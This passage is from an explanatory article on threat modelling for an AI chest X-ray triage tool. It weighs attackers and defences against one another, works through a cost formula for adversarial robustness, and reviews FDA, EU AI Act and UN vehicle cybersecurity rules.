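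The intruder wants one patient's collapsed lung to go unnoticed overnight, and has stolen a password for the PACS. A small perturbation could work here because the tool alone decides which films the radiologist reads first. The radiologist would probably read the film correctly the next day, but the patient could die before then. But an intruder with that much access may find it easier to change the film's place in the queue or the label that sends it to the tool. To deceive the radiologist as well, the intruder would have to erase the collapsed lung from the film.

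The extortionist wants money and doesn't care which answers are wrong. Chang and colleagues write that criminals often break into hospital systems to install ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. In one case, malware prevented Illinois hospitals from submitting claims to Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Ransomware attacks availability rather than integrity, but the assessment must include it because it is probably the extortionist's cheapest option.

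The extortionist could instead alter a few films and demand payment for revealing which ones, as Mirsky and colleagues suggested. The extortionist would need only one or two convincing examples and a hospital that can't tell which of its files are genuine. At two minutes a film, rereading a year's X-rays would take more than 3,300 hours, and the radiologists might still miss a good forgery.

None of the three would choose a small perturbation first, but a different payment rule could change that. If the insurer compared each film with the patient's earlier ones and no radiologist read it, the clinic would have a good reason to keep the patient's own film and change it only slightly. Its position would then be much like that of the dermatologist with borderline lesions.

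### What does each defence leave open?

The table shows the easiest route left to each attacker after the hospital or insurer adds one defence, assuming the insurer already asks for an urgent result with every bill.

| Defence added | Clinic | Intruder | Extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | Send a sick patient's film | Change the queue | Ransomware |
| Signature from the X-ray machine, checked just before the tool reads the film | X-ray a sick person under the healthy patient's name | Change the queue or the tool's answer | Ransomware |
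| Comparison with earlier films | Edit the patient's own film, or choose patients with no earlier films | Change the queue | Ransomware |
| Insurer waits for the radiologist's report | Send a sick patient's film, which also convinces the radiologist | Change the queue | Ransomware |
| Radiologist looks at every film within the hour | Send a sick patient's film | Erase the collapsed lung from the film | Ransomware |
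| Offline backups | Send a sick patient's film | Change the queue | Threaten to publish patients' records |

Adversarial training doesn't change the easiest route for any of the three attackers. Signatures don't prevent ransomware, but they remove the extortionist's second option, because software could check a year's films and list the altered ones. They help less against the clinic, because it controls its own X-ray machine. The insurer might do better to ask patients whether they had the CT scans on their bills.

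Raff and colleagues suggest several such measures. A company can require users to register before submitting anything, or add human-written rules to the model's decision. It can also retrain the model every few months, so that a perturbation computed for the old version may no longer work. Retraining wouldn't stop the clinic, because a sick patient's film should get an urgent result from any competent version of the model.

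They still recommend robust models in some situations, and robustness is most useful when thieves have already copied the model or its data, or when customers receive software that an attacker could take apart. They also advise governments, banks and companies that supply models to many others to take the threat seriously, because a successful attack would be especially valuable. A manufacturer that installs a triage tool in hundreds of hospitals might belong in that group, even if no single hospital does.

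### How much accuracy is robustness worth?

Raff and colleagues, like Goodfellow, weigh a robust model's extra mistakes against the attacks it would stop, but they also assign a cost to each kind of error and compare the ordinary and robust models by expected cost per prediction. The ordinary model has accuracy A, and the robust model A − z. A share p of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n, and an error caused by an attack c_a.

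They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. The two models cost the same when

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

The left side is the expected cost of the ordinary model and the right side is that of the robust one. If both kinds of error cost the same, c_n and c_a cancel. The left side becomes 1 − A + pA and the right side becomes 1 − A + z, so

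z = pA

This is the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, so the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points and must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Attacks may do much more harm than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bad loan, where an honest borrower may repay some of the money but a fraudster may move it abroad. They don't work through an example with unequal costs, so the formulas and figures below go beyond their paper, although they start from the same equation. If r is the cost of an attack error divided by the cost of an ordinary one, the equation simplifies to

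r p(A − z) = (1 − p)z

The left side is the saving on attacked inputs, and the right side is the cost of the extra mistakes on all the others. Solving for z gives

z = r p A / (1 − p + r p)

Suppose the triage tool is 95% accurate, one film in 10,000 is an attack (p = 0.0001), and an attack error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one (r = 100). Then z is about 0.94 percentage points. In a year, the robust model would prevent about 9.4 of the 10 successful attacks, which would justify accepting about 940 more ordinary errors.

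That calculation assumes that every attack is a small perturbation. If only a share q of them are, and the rest work equally well against both models, the saving shrinks and the formula becomes

z = r q p A / (1 − p + r q p)

If a tenth of the attacks are small perturbations, q is 0.1 and z falls to about 0.09 percentage points. The hospital should then accept at most about 95 additional ordinary errors a year. For the three attackers in this example, q could be close to zero.

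Published robust models lose far more accuracy than this. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 compared with ordinary models of similar design. A robust triage tool with the same loss would be worthwhile only if the hospital expected at least 87 attacks a year among its 100,000 films, assuming every attack was a small perturbation. If only a tenth were small perturbations, the threshold would rise to about 860 attacks a year. The loss on chest X-rays could be different.

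The cost of training also matters. Suppose 1% of films are attacks, all of them small perturbations, both kinds of error cost the same, and the robust model loses 0.5 percentage points of accuracy. It would prevent a net 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 errors per 100 films, or 450 a year. If the robust model cost an extra $450,000 a year to develop and maintain, each error would have to cost at least $1,000 to justify the expense.

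These formulas simplify the problem in several ways:

- They treat the robust model as almost immune to small perturbations. The best CIFAR-10 model classifies only about 75% of attacked images correctly, which would reduce the 0.94 points to about 0.75.
- They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, which would reduce the 0.94 points to about 0.3.
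- They use one average cost for all attacks, although an unnecessary CT scan and a death are very different harms.
- They treat p and q as fixed. Attackers may switch methods once the hospital installs a robust model, which would lower q. If someone starts selling an easy tool for perturbing X-rays, both could rise quickly.

The hospital is unlikely to know p. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns that past incidents and modelling can't give the probability of a cyberattack. It recommends judging how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer should either assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption. A weakness that a hired tester can exploit will probably become easier for criminals to exploit over the device's lifetime.

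The hospital can still use the formula in reverse, by judging whether 87 or 860 attacks a year is believable rather than guessing p.

Raff and colleagues suggest estimating an upper limit for p by having experts check a random sample of the model's answers. A successful small perturbation would appear in the sample as an error. But if the tool is wrong about 5% of the time anyway, counting errors shows only that successful perturbations affect no more than about 5% of films. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in 10,000, experts would have to examine about 30,000 random films and find no attacks. Even a check that large wouldn't reveal the clinic's swapped films, because the experts would agree with the tool that those films show disease.

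### What do US regulators ask for?

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, issued in final form on 3 February 2026, recommends that manufacturers include a threat model when they apply to sell a device. The guidance isn't binding, but US law requires makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show how they manage cybersecurity. In one FDA example, a nursing station's alarm software lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer's data don't resolve the problem, the agency would probably not clear the software through its usual route, which relies on similarity to an existing device.

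The threat model should cover the whole system around the device, from the supply chain to disposal, and state its assumptions. The FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, delete or replay the data on it. Under that assumption, the triage tool's maker has to plan for swapped and repeated films as well as faint noise.

In its guidance, the FDA distinguishes integrity from authenticity. Data have integrity if nobody has changed them without permission, and are authentic if they also came from a known and trusted source. The FDA also notes that cryptographic checks don't establish whether data are valid. A correctly signed film of the wrong patient would pass these checks. For critical commands, the FDA recommends protection against replay, such as a number that the system accepts only once.

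These recommendations address tampering in the data pipeline directly, whatever the size of the change.

The FDA published a separate draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in January 2025. Taylor (2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*) reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The draft lists "model evasion" as a risk, meaning that attackers create or modify inputs to make a model misclassify them. It sets no limit on the size of the change, so the term covers both small perturbations and inputs made from scratch. It suggests countering evasion with adversarial training and strict checks that the data follow expected patterns. It also asks manufacturers to explain how they manage any loss of accuracy from adversarial training.

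Neither suggestion would stop the clinic, because a sick patient's film is an ordinary chest X-ray and follows every expected pattern. The draft recommends cryptographic hashes and data authentication, but lists them under data poisoning and forged data rather than evasion. Its section on monitoring devices after sale also mentions corruption in the data pipeline, but the examples are missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types. A manufacturer that treated the evasion paragraph as a complete checklist could therefore defend the model against small perturbations but leave the films open to replacement.

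### What do the EU and UN rules cover?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err (adversarial examples or model evasion). As in the FDA's draft, the definition doesn't limit how large the change to an input can be.

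A swapped film fits this definition poorly because the tool correctly recognises the disease in the film it receives. Article 15 also requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. That requirement would cover the intruder in the PACS and probably the extortionist, but the clinic is harder to place because it has permission to send films. The article mentions both attacks on the model and attacks on the wider system, but it doesn't distinguish small perturbations from replaced data.

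These requirements don't apply yet. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed areas such as biometrics, employment and education.
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

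Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI-enabled medical devices are still covered by the high-risk rules after a political agreement in May 2026. The triage tool would probably have to comply from August 2028. A bank's face check may not have to comply, because the Act's list of biometric systems excludes those that only confirm a person is who they claim to be.

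Cars mostly follow separate rules. UN Regulation No. 155, adopted in 2020, requires carmakers to have an approved cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks to each vehicle type. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that carmakers have to consider. These include false satellite-navigation messages, unauthorised hardware that intercepts data inside the vehicle, replacement of genuine sensors, and manipulation of what a sensor measures, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The annex therefore covers the sensor and the data pipeline fairly well.

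The original list has no separate entry for inputs computed to mislead a neural network. A carmaker could include a patterned sticker on a road sign in its general risk assessment, but the sticker doesn't fit easily among the listed threats because nobody has touched the car, its sensors or its data. A carmaker working only from the list could overlook the sticker, just as a medical manufacturer working only from the FDA's evasion paragraph could overlook a swapped film.
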